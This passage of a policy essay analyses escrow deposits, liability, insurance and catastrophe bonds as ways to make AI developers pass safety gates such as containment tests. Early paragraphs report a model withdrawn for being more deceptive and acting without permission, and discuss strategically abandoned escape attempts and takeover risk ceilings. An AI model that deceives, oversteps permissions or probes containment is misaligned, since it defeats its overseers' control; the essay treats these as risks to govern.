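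OpenAI has already stopped work based on such evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs and tests to gather more evidence about the model's behavior. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

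But OpenAI decided what evidence it needed for the August run, judged that evidence itself and restarted the run on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outside body has to approve them.

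thezvi thinks the September guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but doubts that they would add up to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One complaint is that the guidelines do not count an attempted escape as an incident if something prevents it or the model calls it off for strategic reasons. For an escrow, leaving out such attempts would be a serious mistake. The developer could pass because its barriers had held so far, even though the model was repeatedly testing them.

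Support for the general principle now extends beyond OpenAI. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’*, reports that Amodei wants legislation to prevent companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they meet corresponding safety standards, as well as third-party audits that could block the deployment of unsafe systems. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. That body could give escrow verifiers a common definition of an acceptable safety case, though the companies would have helped write the standard they have to meet.

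### A ceiling on assessed risk

A safety case still needs a definition of "safe enough". AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling on estimated risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe during a coming period, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below the ceiling. This suits an escrow in one respect, because each tranche also pays for a definite future period.

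The group's example is a ceiling of about 1 percent a month on each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover. It imagines that AI companies working at full speed would take 1.5 years to go from automating all programming to building AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of takeover. It supposes that with regulation, the United States could reduce the risk to around 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. Dividing that risk among three companies gives roughly 1 percent per company per month. This matches the 40 percent total if the regulated period also lasts about 18 months and each month's risk is independent, since the risk over 54 company-months would be 1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup>, or about 42 percent.

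The group presents these figures as illustrative and says it is highly uncertain about the underlying questions. It calls the 1 percent risk threshold enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Even so, the group thinks companies might find 1 percent extremely difficult to achieve while AI is changing so fast.

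A monthly ceiling also lets total risk grow over time. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined risk of about 66 percent after three years. The last tranche in the example pays for 100 days, so a ceiling of 1 percent a month would allow a risk of about 3.3 percent before the run ended. An escrow could instead set one risk limit for each tranche and another for the whole run.

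Small differences in opinion could then decide whether the developer received $400 million. Suppose three assessors with equal weight estimate the monthly risk at 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8 percent. The average is 1.1 percent, so the developer fails. If the developer persuades the most worried assessor to lower the estimate to 1.2 percent, the average falls to 0.9 percent and it passes. Using the median would reduce any one assessor's influence, but it would also ignore an assessor who noticed a danger the others missed.

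Experience would do little to correct a lenient assessor. If the true risk over the 100 days were 10 percent instead of 3.3, there would still be a 90 percent chance that nothing happened, and the low estimate would seem right. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project notes that a late threshold, such as a billion deaths, could be met only after governments had lost the power to respond. An early one, such as the chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centres, is more useful but harder to agree on.

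The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to accept that their systems are safe, and says an institution able to resist this pressure is difficult to build. The METR risk report it cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimates, so there is little existing practice to follow. The project also fears that a badly run system could displace rules that are harder to game, such as limits on how companies use their compute. Bias would be hard to prove because the result depends on an assessor's judgement. An escrow should therefore probably use a risk ceiling only as an additional condition. A low estimate could then stop a tranche from being withheld on vague fears, but could never release one after a failed containment test.

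## When a locked deposit would change a developer's behaviour

A sound test at a gate restrains a developer only if the developer would lose more by cheating than it would gain. Suppose a developer hides a failed containment test to finish its model and start selling it two months sooner. Whether this is profitable depends on the gain from the breach (G), the chance that someone detects and punishes it (p), and the sum the developer then loses (D).

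Economists use a simple rule for fines, which Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set out in detail. Someone who cares only about the average outcome breaks a rule when the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a developer keeps its gain even when caught, its expected profit from a breach is G − pD. The deposit deters it only if that figure is negative, which means

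D > G/p.

If getting caught also wipes out the gain, the developer collects G only when it escapes, so its expected profit is (1 − p)G − pD. The deposit can then be smaller:

D > (1 − p)G/p.

Which formula applies usually depends on when the verifier discovers the hidden test. If the discovery comes a year after the model went on sale, the developer has already earned the extra revenue. If it comes before the sale and the verifier makes the developer repeat the work, the developer loses the head start.

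The table shows the deposit needed to deter a breach worth $500 million.

| Chance of detection and punishment | Deposit needed if the gain is kept | Deposit needed if the gain is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $556 million | $56 million |
| 80% | $625 million | $125 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 20% | $2.5 billion | $2 billion |

In the $1 billion example, $400 million is still locked at the last gate. With even odds of punishment, that is too little to deter the developer under either formula. If the developer keeps the gain when punished, $400 million would not be enough even if punishment were certain. If it loses the gain, the chance of punishment would have to be above 56 percent. At the first two gates, where $900 million and $700 million are locked, even odds would be enough if the developer loses the gain, but not if it keeps it.

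A gain of $500 million is fairly modest, at less than three days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although revenue is not profit. A 50 percent chance of punishment may also be harder to achieve than it sounds. If the verifier has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of three steps (noticing the breach, gathering enough evidence to allege misconduct and persuading the expert panel), the developer has only a 51 percent chance of being punished.

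Polinsky and Shavell show that a government can often save money by setting high fines and catching fewer offenders, because a fine costs society little to impose. But someone has to finance a deposit whether or not anyone breaks the rules. If the developer borrows at 9 percent and the locked money earns 4 percent, locking up an extra $375 million costs about $13 million over a 250-day run. Raising the chance of punishment from 50 to 80 percent would reduce the required deposit by the same $375 million in both columns of the table. If doubling a $5 million verification budget achieved that, it would cost less than the larger deposit.

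### Withheld money and forfeited money

These calculations assume that the developer loses the whole $400 million, which is often untrue when the money belongs to an investor. If the developer can raise the same sum elsewhere, it loses at most the extra cost of the new financing.

Suppose the developer borrows $400 million for two years at an interest rate 5 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have paid. The extra interest makes D $40 million. With a 50% chance of punishment, that deters breaches worth up to $20 million if the developer keeps the gain when punished, or $40 million if it forfeits the gain. Ten idle days while it arranged the loan would add $40 million to D. A lender that knew why the holder had withheld the last tranche might also charge more or refuse to lend, so a public verdict would deter better than a confidential one. But the original funder may be tempted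 to pay anyway.

If the developer cannot replace the withheld money at any price, it loses the profit it expected from the finished model, minus whatever it can get for the unfinished one. That loss could be far more than $400 million. Withholding money therefore affects developers with few other backers most and the largest companies least.

This problem does not arise when the developer forfeits its own money. A developer that forfeits $400 million is $400 million poorer whatever it does next. It can borrow the same amount to finish training, but it has to repay the loan. In the example above, it would lose $440 million in total, including the extra interest. The same applies if investors have already received shares for the full $1 billion, because the locked money then effectively belongs to the company.

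Forfeiture can still deter a company with a large cash reserve. If the company weighs gains against losses in dollars, its choice depends on how D compares with G, because forfeiting D loses it the same number of dollars however rich it is. Polinsky and Shavell add that people who dislike risk are easier to deter, so a cautious board might respond to a smaller deposit than the formulas require. A chief executive who believes that finishing second means ruin might be deterred only by a much larger one.

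The person who hides the failed test may also have much less to lose than the company. A manager could earn a bonus for an early release and leave before the panel reached its decision. The parties could lock part of senior managers' pay along with the company's deposit, but this would give those managers a personal reason to pressure the verifier.

### The cost to honest developers

A false failure is a verdict that the developer missed a milestone it had in fact met. Suppose this happens 5 percent of the time. If the developer forfeits the $400 million locked at the last gate, the expected cost to an honest developer is 0.05 × $400 million, or $20 million. If failure means only a 30-day delay costing $120 million, the expected cost is $6 million.

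The difference between forfeiture and delay grows over the whole run. With a 5 percent error rate at each of the three gates, an honest developer has about a 14 percent chance of at least one false failure. The expected loss would be about $96 million, almost a tenth of the budget, if each false failure forfeited everything still locked, and $18 million if it only caused a delay. A developer would sign the forfeiture contract only if it expected at least $96 million in return, for example through cheaper capital or a better reputation.

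False failures also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell explain that punishing the innocent reduces the advantage of obeying the rule, as does acquitting the guilty. If the developer has a 50 percent chance of forfeiting its deposit when it cheats and a 5 percent chance when it doesn't, cheating raises the risk by only 45 percentage points. The deposit needed to deter a breach worth $500 million then rises from $1 billion to $1.11 billion if the developer keeps the gain when caught, and from $500 million to $556 million if it loses the gain.

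The panel could demand stronger proof before ordering forfeiture, but more cheats would then escape it. Suppose the higher standard reduced the risk of forfeiture from 5 to 1 percent for honest developers and from 50 to 40 percent for cheats. Cheating would then raise the risk by 39 percentage points, and the larger of the two required deposits would be $1.28 billion. But an honest developer's expected loss from a deposit of a given size would fall by four fifths. That trade-off may be worthwhile in a voluntary scheme, since a developer that fears wrongful forfeiture can refuse to join.

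Errors can also make people too careful. Polinsky and Shavell note that when a test measures care imprecisely, people often do more than the standard requires so that an unlucky measurement will not count against them. A developer might similarly aim for a containment score well above the pass mark. This would be welcome if it made the model safer, but wasteful if the developer spent money coaching the model for the test.

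Polinsky and Shavell's analysis also supports different penalties for different breaches. When the same inspection can reveal both minor and serious violations, they recommend that the penalty rise with the harm and reach its maximum only for the worst offences. An embedded verifier's access could likewise reveal either a late report or a forged test result. If both cost $400 million, a developer that had already reported late would lose no more money by forging a result.

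### When a deposit stops working

A deposit between countries faces many of the same problems. Patell and Guest find that the United States would keep its promise not to threaten its rivals if its deposit were at least as large as the gain from breaking that promise. This matches the first formula, G/p, when detection is certain (p = 1). In their basic model, a large enough deposit makes an aggressive government act like a peaceful one, but does not reveal whether the government is aggressive or peaceful.

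Patell and Guest contrast such a deposit with a sunk cost, which a government pays whether or not it keeps its word. A sunk cost does not change the later decision, and an aggressive government would pay it too if that stopped its rivals from attacking first. By day 150 of the example run, the $600 million already spent on training is also a sunk cost. It shows that the developer is serious about building the model, but only the $400 million still locked can deter a breach.

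Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with a national deposit. One is deciding when to return it. If the contract sets a date, the United States can keep its promise until then, collect its assets and break the promise the next day. They suggest either indefinitely locking up something the owner can still use, such as chips in another country, or returning the deposit a considerable time after American AI reaches an agreed level. The delay would give other countries time to negotiate or catch up.

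This difficulty applies fully to companies, and an escrow that pays for training makes it worse. The holder pays out the last $400 million on day 150, so no escrowed money is at stake during the last 100 days of training or when the developer decides whether to release the model. A separate deposit could stay locked until a year after the model's release. The developer could also leave the same deposit in place for its next model, so that it never had a convenient time to breach the agreement. It would want a way to leave the arrangement eventually, perhaps with a long notice period during which the verifier kept its access.

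Another difficulty is that voters may not accept a deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government. Patell and Guest also describe a "power shift" problem, in which powerful AI could make a country so much richer that a deposit which looked enormous when it made the promise would later seem trivial. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows or, more speculatively, depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

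A company's deposit could become too small in the same way. If a better model raised the gain from a breach from $500 million to $5 billion, the smaller of the two required deposits would also rise from $500 million to $5 billion, assuming even odds of punishment. The company could lock up its own shares, whose value would rise with its prospects. But the shares might also fall sharply after a scandal, just when the holder needed to impose the penalty.

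A country with powerful AI might still take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest partly address this by having the holder destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack, so that the United States would have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time. This problem mostly does not arise with companies, because they have no armies, and police and courts would protect the holder. A developer could still sue to freeze the forfeiture, lobby the government to intervene or try to steal the signing keys. The risk would be greater if the government wanted the training run to continue.

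Patell and Guest also worry that a government's intentions can change between making a promise and being tempted to break it. A company's intentions can change too, when it gets a new chief executive or owner. A deposit handles this better than a promise, because the new leaders face the same loss as the old ones. But if they value winning the race more, G is larger for them, and a deposit that deterred their predecessors may not deter them.

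### Safety work that no gate measures

The formulas favour a large deposit, but a large reward for passing one test can lead people to neglect work the test does not cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores, who may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some may cheat. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher giving her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

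Their model of a home builder shows how strong the effect can be. The builder divides a fixed number of hours between work the owner can measure, such as finishing on time, and work the owner can't, such as attention to detail. An hour of either takes the same effort, and the builder is willing to work those hours for a fixed wage. Without a bonus, the builder has no reason to prefer either kind of work and will divide the time as the owner asks. If the owner offers even a small bonus for finishing on time, the builder earns the most by spending every hour on that. If a house built without attention to detail is worthless to the owner, the best bonus is zero.

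Suppose the gate on day 150 depends on a containment test, and the developer has 100 safety researchers. Managers might move 60 of them onto preparing for the test. Those 60 would stop investigating strange behaviour that nobody had asked about, and stop checking whether the test made sense. The developer might pass with an excellent score and still know less about its model than it would have without the gate.

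A funder may still do better with a safety milestone than without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's zero bonus works because the owner controls all the builder's rewards. A funder does not control all of a developer's rewards, since customers and investors already pay the developer to finish quickly. If the funder dropped the containment test, those 60 researchers might end up working on the product instead. The zero bonus also depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same time. In their model, when doing more of one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can encourage both. Better monitoring software, for instance, could help the developer pass the test and also reveal problems nobody had expected.

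Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. An escrow contract could therefore prohibit bonuses for early release. They also find that rules can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. The contract might forbid staff from running the model without monitoring, since compliance is easier to check than the quality of their research. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. One team could prepare the evidence for the gate while a second investigated whatever it found worrying. The second team would have guaranteed staff and pay that did not depend on the verdict.

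### Liability, insurance and catastrophe bonds

Other financial arrangements are meant to make a company pay for the risks it takes. They differ mainly in what triggers the payment and who bears the cost.

| Arrangement | What triggers the loss | Who bears it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeitable deposit | A proven breach, even if no harm follows | The developer | The size of the deposit |
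| Liability | Harm and a successful claim | The developer | The developer's assets |
| Liability insurance | Harm and a successful claim | The insurer, while the developer pays premiums | The amount of cover |
| Catastrophe bond | A disaster defined in the contract | Investors, while the developer pays them interest | The money investors put in |

Liability has the advantage of applying to developers that never agreed to an escrow, but a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this limit for accidents whose harm exceeds the assets of whoever causes them. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million, even if a court is certain to hold it responsible. It would therefore refuse to spend $250 million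 on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the expected harm is four times that amount.

A deposit could close that gap. If skipping the precaution also carried a 50 percent chance of forfeiting $400 million, the developer's expected loss would rise to $300 million, and the precaution would be worth buying. The panel could impose the penalty before any disaster happened, which matters most for disasters so large that no court would be left to hear the claim. However, the parties have to know in advance which precaution to require. Liability leaves that choice to the developer, which may know of a better one.

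A required deposit could also exclude smaller companies. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that requiring companies to have enough assets may make them more careful, but may also keep out some whose work would be worthwhile. A careful new AI company might be unable to lock up $400 million that a careless giant could easily spare. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, alter Shavell's model so that people influence how much harm an accident does rather than how likely it is, and show that it can then be best to ban outright those who could not pay for the harm. AI precautions can affect both the likelihood of an accident and the harm it does, so the theory does not settle how strict to be with companies that cannot afford a deposit.

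Compulsory insurance is one way to let such companies take part. Shavell finds that it tends to make them more careful if insurers can see how careful they are, and less careful otherwise. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a reckless one charges both the same premium and then pays for the reckless one's accidents. For the same reason, an escrow contract should prohibit the developer from insuring its deposit. Otherwise the insurer would bear the $400 million loss, and the developer would lose only the increase in its next premium.

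Evidence from the Texas oil industry suggests that financial requirements can change firms' behaviour. A 2001 law made drillers buy private insurance for damage they could not pay for themselves. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that the requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms and reduced their production. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

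That is stronger evidence than a theoretical model, but the Texas insurers could judge drillers by their history, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Texas also had larger and cleaner firms ready to take over the work. The largest AI developers are the ones building the most capable models, so moving more work to them would not necessarily reduce the danger.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that ordinary insurance cannot cover extreme AI risks because insurers have no stable record of past damage to price from, and a single disaster could exceed any insurer's capital. It proposes catastrophe bonds instead, which investors already buy to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest each year, and if a defined AI disaster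 occurred, some or all of their money would go towards the damage.

The proposal estimates that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year to such disasters. It adds four to six times that loss to compensate them for taking on a new and poorly understood risk, for a total of 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million annually, the $50 million could support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers describes this as a minimum and says the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even that would cover only a small part of the losses from an extreme disaster.

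Unlike an escrow deposit, a catastrophe bond puts investors' money at risk instead of the developer's. The developer's incentive comes from the interest rate, which would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices. If a poor rating added 4 percentage points to the interest on $100 million of cover, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, the cost of one day of training in the example run. It would probably not delay a valuable model by two months to save that amount. A regulator could strengthen the incentive by requiring much more cover, as AI Frontiers suggests. But investors may hesitate to supply it, because a disaster big enough to trigger the bond would probably also reduce the value of their shares in AI companies.

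The bonds also need a clear trigger. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human help, would allow faster payment but might not correspond to a real catastrophe. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it to the victims. This escrow would hold compensation after an accident, so it could operate alongside a deposit meant to prevent one.

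## Milestone payments in AI company finance

Investors already pay AI developers in instalments that depend on conditions. These deals are staged investment, not escrow. The published conditions concern a developer's business, corporate form, capabilities or data centres, and none is a safety milestone. But the deals show how funders behave when billions of dollars depend on a condition.

### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

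The best documented case began on 27 February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at the end of March and $35 billion later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to American securities regulators, the $35 billion would fall due once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon could pay all or part of it earlier. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028, or sooner if a related agreement between the companies ended.

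The companies removed the definition of the milestone from the published contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026). Before the signing, three people involved told The Information, a technology news site, that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches human abilities. Altman then told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the contract had no AGI clause. But his remark doesn't rule out the reported condition, which would have triggered a payment rather than ended the deal.

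Amazon kept the $35 billion in the meantime. An Amazon subsidiary signed the contract, and OpenAI relied on a guarantee from the parent company and on OpenAI's right to ask a court to order payment. The published text names no independent verifier. OpenAI had to tell Amazon within two business days that the milestone had occurred, and Amazon would pay five business days after that. At each payment, OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify that the company had kept its side of the agreement. Amazon could waive the conditions on its own obligation, and the two companies could change any term by agreeing in writing. Nobody else had a right under the contract to enforce it.

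Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it had paid.

According to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had met neither condition. LiFO's *Amazon*, which also draws on the Financial Times, gives the same account. But 张 describes the secret milestone as a major breakthrough in AI technology, while LiFO describes it as the presentation of an innovative product, so even its general nature is uncertain.

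张 also gives a possible reason for the payment. People familiar with the matter said Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. The old contract had given Microsoft almost exclusive control over OpenAI's cloud services, and Microsoft had considered suing over the Amazon deal. If this account is right, Amazon probably cared more about being able to sell computing capacity to OpenAI than about the milestone.

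### Whether early payment is a waiver

Waiving a condition means giving up the right to insist on it. Amazon probably did not waive the milestone in that sense. The milestone determined when Amazon had to pay, and Amazon used a separate clause that gave it the option to pay sooner. It may have waived one of the other conditions, several of which are also secret, but there is no public evidence that it did.

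OpenAI had not missed a deadline either, because the commitment had more than two years left to run. LiFO reports that people expected OpenAI to list its shares in 2027, which would have obliged Amazon to pay. Amazon may therefore have just made a payment early that it expected to make anyway, so the case is weak evidence that funders overlook failed milestones.

For the developer, though, the option had much the same effect as a waiver, because OpenAI received $35 billion without meeting either condition. The milestone protected OpenAI against a funder that might be reluctant to pay, but it could not restrain OpenAI, because Amazon was free to pay even if the milestone was not met. A safety milestone has to forbid payment until the developer passes. The escrow agreement should explicitly rule out early release, because if it only required the holder to release the tranche after a pass, the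 parties could argue that the holder was also allowed to release it earlier.

Amazon also earns money when OpenAI uses more compute. According to Axios' *Amazon deal with OpenAI shakes up AI landscape* (2026), OpenAI committed to spend $138 billion on Amazon's chips and hardware over eight years. In the $1 billion example, suppose the funder is also the cloud provider and makes 30 cents of profit on every dollar the developer spends with it. If the developer spends the whole $400 million tranche there, the funder gets $120 million back as profit, so the tranche costs it a net $280 million. A funder that is also a supplier therefore has an extra reason to release money after a failed gate.

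### Conditions on revenue, corporate form and data centres

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can similarly tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A revenue target is a capability milestone and gives Anthropic the usual incentive to rush.

Setting a revenue target that stays demanding is also hard. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 46 percent in one quarter, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third. At that rate, a target that looked ambitious in spring could be easy to meet by autumn.

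A funder may even be able to influence whether the developer meets the target. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. A cloud company could promote the models less to avoid a payment, or more to trigger one. There is no evidence that Google has done either, but an escrow milestone should not depend on a figure that the funder can change.

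In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion in December.

This is the most encouraging case for escrow, because SoftBank made a large sum conditional on OpenAI reorganising, and OpenAI did so before SoftBank paid it. OpenAI had other reasons to reorganise, so it's hard to know how much the condition contributed. SoftBank also wanted the change for its own benefit, since a more conventional company is easier to invest in and to list. But a safety milestone that delays the model usually costs the funder money, at least in the short run.

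SoftBank's deal also shows how an investor who pays in stages might run short of money. SoftBank sold its entire holding in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.8 billion, partly to pay for its AI commitments. If it had failed to raise enough, OpenAI might have met the condition and still not received the full sum.

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) An outsider could check that milestone fairly easily by counting chips and reading electricity meters. But it rewards the developer for adding compute, whereas a safety escrow would normally limit how much the developer could use before the next gate.

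The letter was not binding. Nvidia put $30 billion into the same February 2026 funding round as Amazon, according to GeekWire. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the following month that the full $100 billion investment would probably not happen. The chipmaker AMD made a related deal with OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI can earn up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises.

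### Why a funder pays after a failed gate

None of these deals shows what a funder would do if a developer failed a safety test late in an expensive run, but the $1 billion example illustrates the funder's incentives. Suppose a finished model is worth $900 million to the funder and an unfinished one is worth nothing, whether or not the model passes the test. On day 150 the funder has spent $600 million, which it cannot recover. Paying the last $400 million for a model worth $900 million would gain it $500 million, while refusing would gain it nothing.

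| Gate | Already spent | Cost of finishing | Funder's gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 25 | $100 million | $900 million | $0 |
| Day 75 | $300 million | $700 million | $200 million |
| Day 150 | $600 million | $400 million | $500 million |

The funder's threat to stop is believable on day 25, when the funder has no more to gain from finishing than from stopping. By day 150 the threat is weak, even though the model is more capable and a failed test may matter more. The developer can work this out before signing, and if it expects the funder to pay anyway, it has little financial reason to prepare for the last gate.

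Economists call this a soft budget constraint, a term János Kornai introduced for state-owned companies that overspent because they expected the government to cover their losses. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that the same thing can happen with a lender that cares only about profit.

In their model, the lender cannot tell good projects from poor ones at the start, and a poor project later turns out to need a second loan. By then the first loan has been spent, so the lender compares only the second loan with what the finished project will bring in. It may lend again even though the project loses money overall. Similarly, the funder in the example spends $1 billion on an AI model worth $900 million and loses $100 million, but at every gate it does at least as well by continuing. In the lending model, borrowers with poor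 projects foresee the second loan and so apply for the first. A lender that could commit to refusing the second loan would discourage them from applying.

A safety failure can also harm people outside the contract. Suppose the model that failed on day 150 has a 10 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage, of which the funder would bear $1 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, four times the $500 million the funder gains by finishing. But the funder's expected share of the damage is only $100 million, so it still expects to gain $400 million by paying.

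Some funders have a reason to refuse anyway. A funder of 30 developers might accept a loss on the first to fail so that the other 29 take their gates seriously. This works less well in frontier AI, where there are few developers and each accounts for a large part of its funders' investment. Amazon, for example, had paid Anthropic $18 billion of a possible $33 billion by the end of July, according to 张, in addition to its $50 billion for OpenAI. If Amazon refused to fund one of them, it could deter only one other company in which it had a comparable investment.

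Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting the loans among several lenders can help. If the original lender cannot afford the second loan, a new lender must make it and takes part of the proceeds. The original lender then has less reason to supervise the project, so the project is likely to be worth less. In the example, if weaker supervision reduced the model's value from $900 million to $350 million, nobody would pay $400 million to finish it.

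That remedy is awkward for AI safety because it works by weakening supervision. Dewatripont and Maskin also warn that divided lending favours projects that pay off quickly. A developer that planned to spend an extra six months investigating its model might look like a poor risk to a group of small lenders, even if the work made the model much safer.

### Whether a neutral holder solves the problem

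A holder with no stake in the model receives the same fee on day 150 whether or not it releases the $400 million, so it has no reason to ignore the certificate. The funder is still tempted to, because it gains $500 million if training continues, but the holder decides whether to release the locked money.

The funder and the developer would therefore both want to cancel the condition, and an escrow holder with no stake in the model has no reason to resist them. Even if the verifier can veto changes to the milestones, the two parties could try to end the whole agreement and recover the money, so the veto has to cover termination too.

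The funder could also leave the money in escrow and pay the developer from another account. Suppose it pays $400 million this way on day 150 and gets the locked $400 million back on day 400. If its borrowing rate is 5 percentage points higher than the rate the locked money earns, the 250-day wait costs it about $14 million, which still leaves it $486 million better off than if it had stopped.

Forfeiting the locked $400 million to a charity after the failure doesn't change this choice, because the funder loses that money whether or not training continues. Spending another $400 million on a model worth $900 million still gains $500 million. The prospect of forfeiture might still make the funder choose a more careful developer at the start.

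A contract could instead penalise the new payment. The funder might promise an outside body $600 million if the funder financed the run after a failed gate. Financing it would then lose $100 million instead of gaining $500 million, so the funder would stop. But this works only if the outside body insists on the penalty. If it accepted $100 million to drop its claim, the funder could finish the model and still gain $400 million. A charity that needed money might accept such an offer.

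The right to enforce the penalty should therefore belong to someone who would be worse off if the unsafe run continued, such as a public body responsible for AI safety. The Amazon contract instead excluded everyone except the two companies. An escrow agreement would need to name the outside body, give it the right to go to court, and bar it from settling for cash while the gate remains failed. Governments can also give in to pressure, but the decision would no longer belong only to companies that profit from the model.

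Locking chip-hours instead of money would be a more direct solution, provided that the developer could not rent enough other chips.

### What venture capital suggests about staging

Venture capital investors have long paid companies in stages and abandoned some along the way. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 companies that had received venture capital. Investors re-examined a company more often when its industry had few physical assets, spent heavily on research or derived much of its value from future growth. In such industries, outsiders find it hardest to see what managers are doing and can recover the least if a company fails. Paying in rounds let investors gather information and stop funding companies that had little chance of going public.

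Gompers' findings suggest that AI training runs suit frequent funding checkpoints, because much of the cost goes into research and rented compute, and an unfinished model may be hard to sell. By that standard, Amazon's two commitments to OpenAI were unusually large stages, although a mature company with billions in revenue is easier to judge than a start-up.

The evidence is less helpful on whether a funder would enforce a safety gate. Venture capitalists stop paying when a company looks unlikely to make money, so stopping is in their own interest, but a model that fails a safety test may still be very profitable. Many companies in Gompers' sample were also young, so their investors were often closer to day 25 of the example than to day 150.

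Payment in stages also gives the recipient a reason to look good at each stage. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) models an entrepreneur whose investor sees an early sign of the project's quality and may then abandon the project. The entrepreneur can improve the sign without improving the project, which Cornelli and Yosha call window dressing. A software company might, for example, offer customers a large discount to sign before the end of the quarter. The investor sees higher sales and pays for the next round, although the discount only moved later sales into this quarter.

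Cornelli and Yosha show that a well-designed convertible security can remove an entrepreneur's incentive to make a project look better than it is. The security gives the investor a claim similar to a loan, which the investor can exchange for shares. If the entrepreneur makes the project look better, the investor is less likely to abandon it but more likely to take the shares, which reduces the entrepreneur's profit.

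That security would not stop a developer from inflating its result on a containment test, because the result reveals little about how valuable the shares will be. An escrow could use the same principle by raising the penalty for a favourable result that later proves misleading. Suppose a model passes a first test, and the verifier normally spends another 15 days on a follow-up, which costs $60 million in idle chips. The developer may skip the follow-up if it accepts an extra $300 million penalty if later evidence shows that the first result was misleading.

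A developer with a sound result might face a 2 percent chance of a wrongful penalty, an expected cost of $6 million, so it would skip the follow-up and save $60 million. A developer that had coached its model for the first test might face a 30 percent chance of exposure, an expected cost of $90 million, so it would choose the follow-up, which might then reveal the problem.

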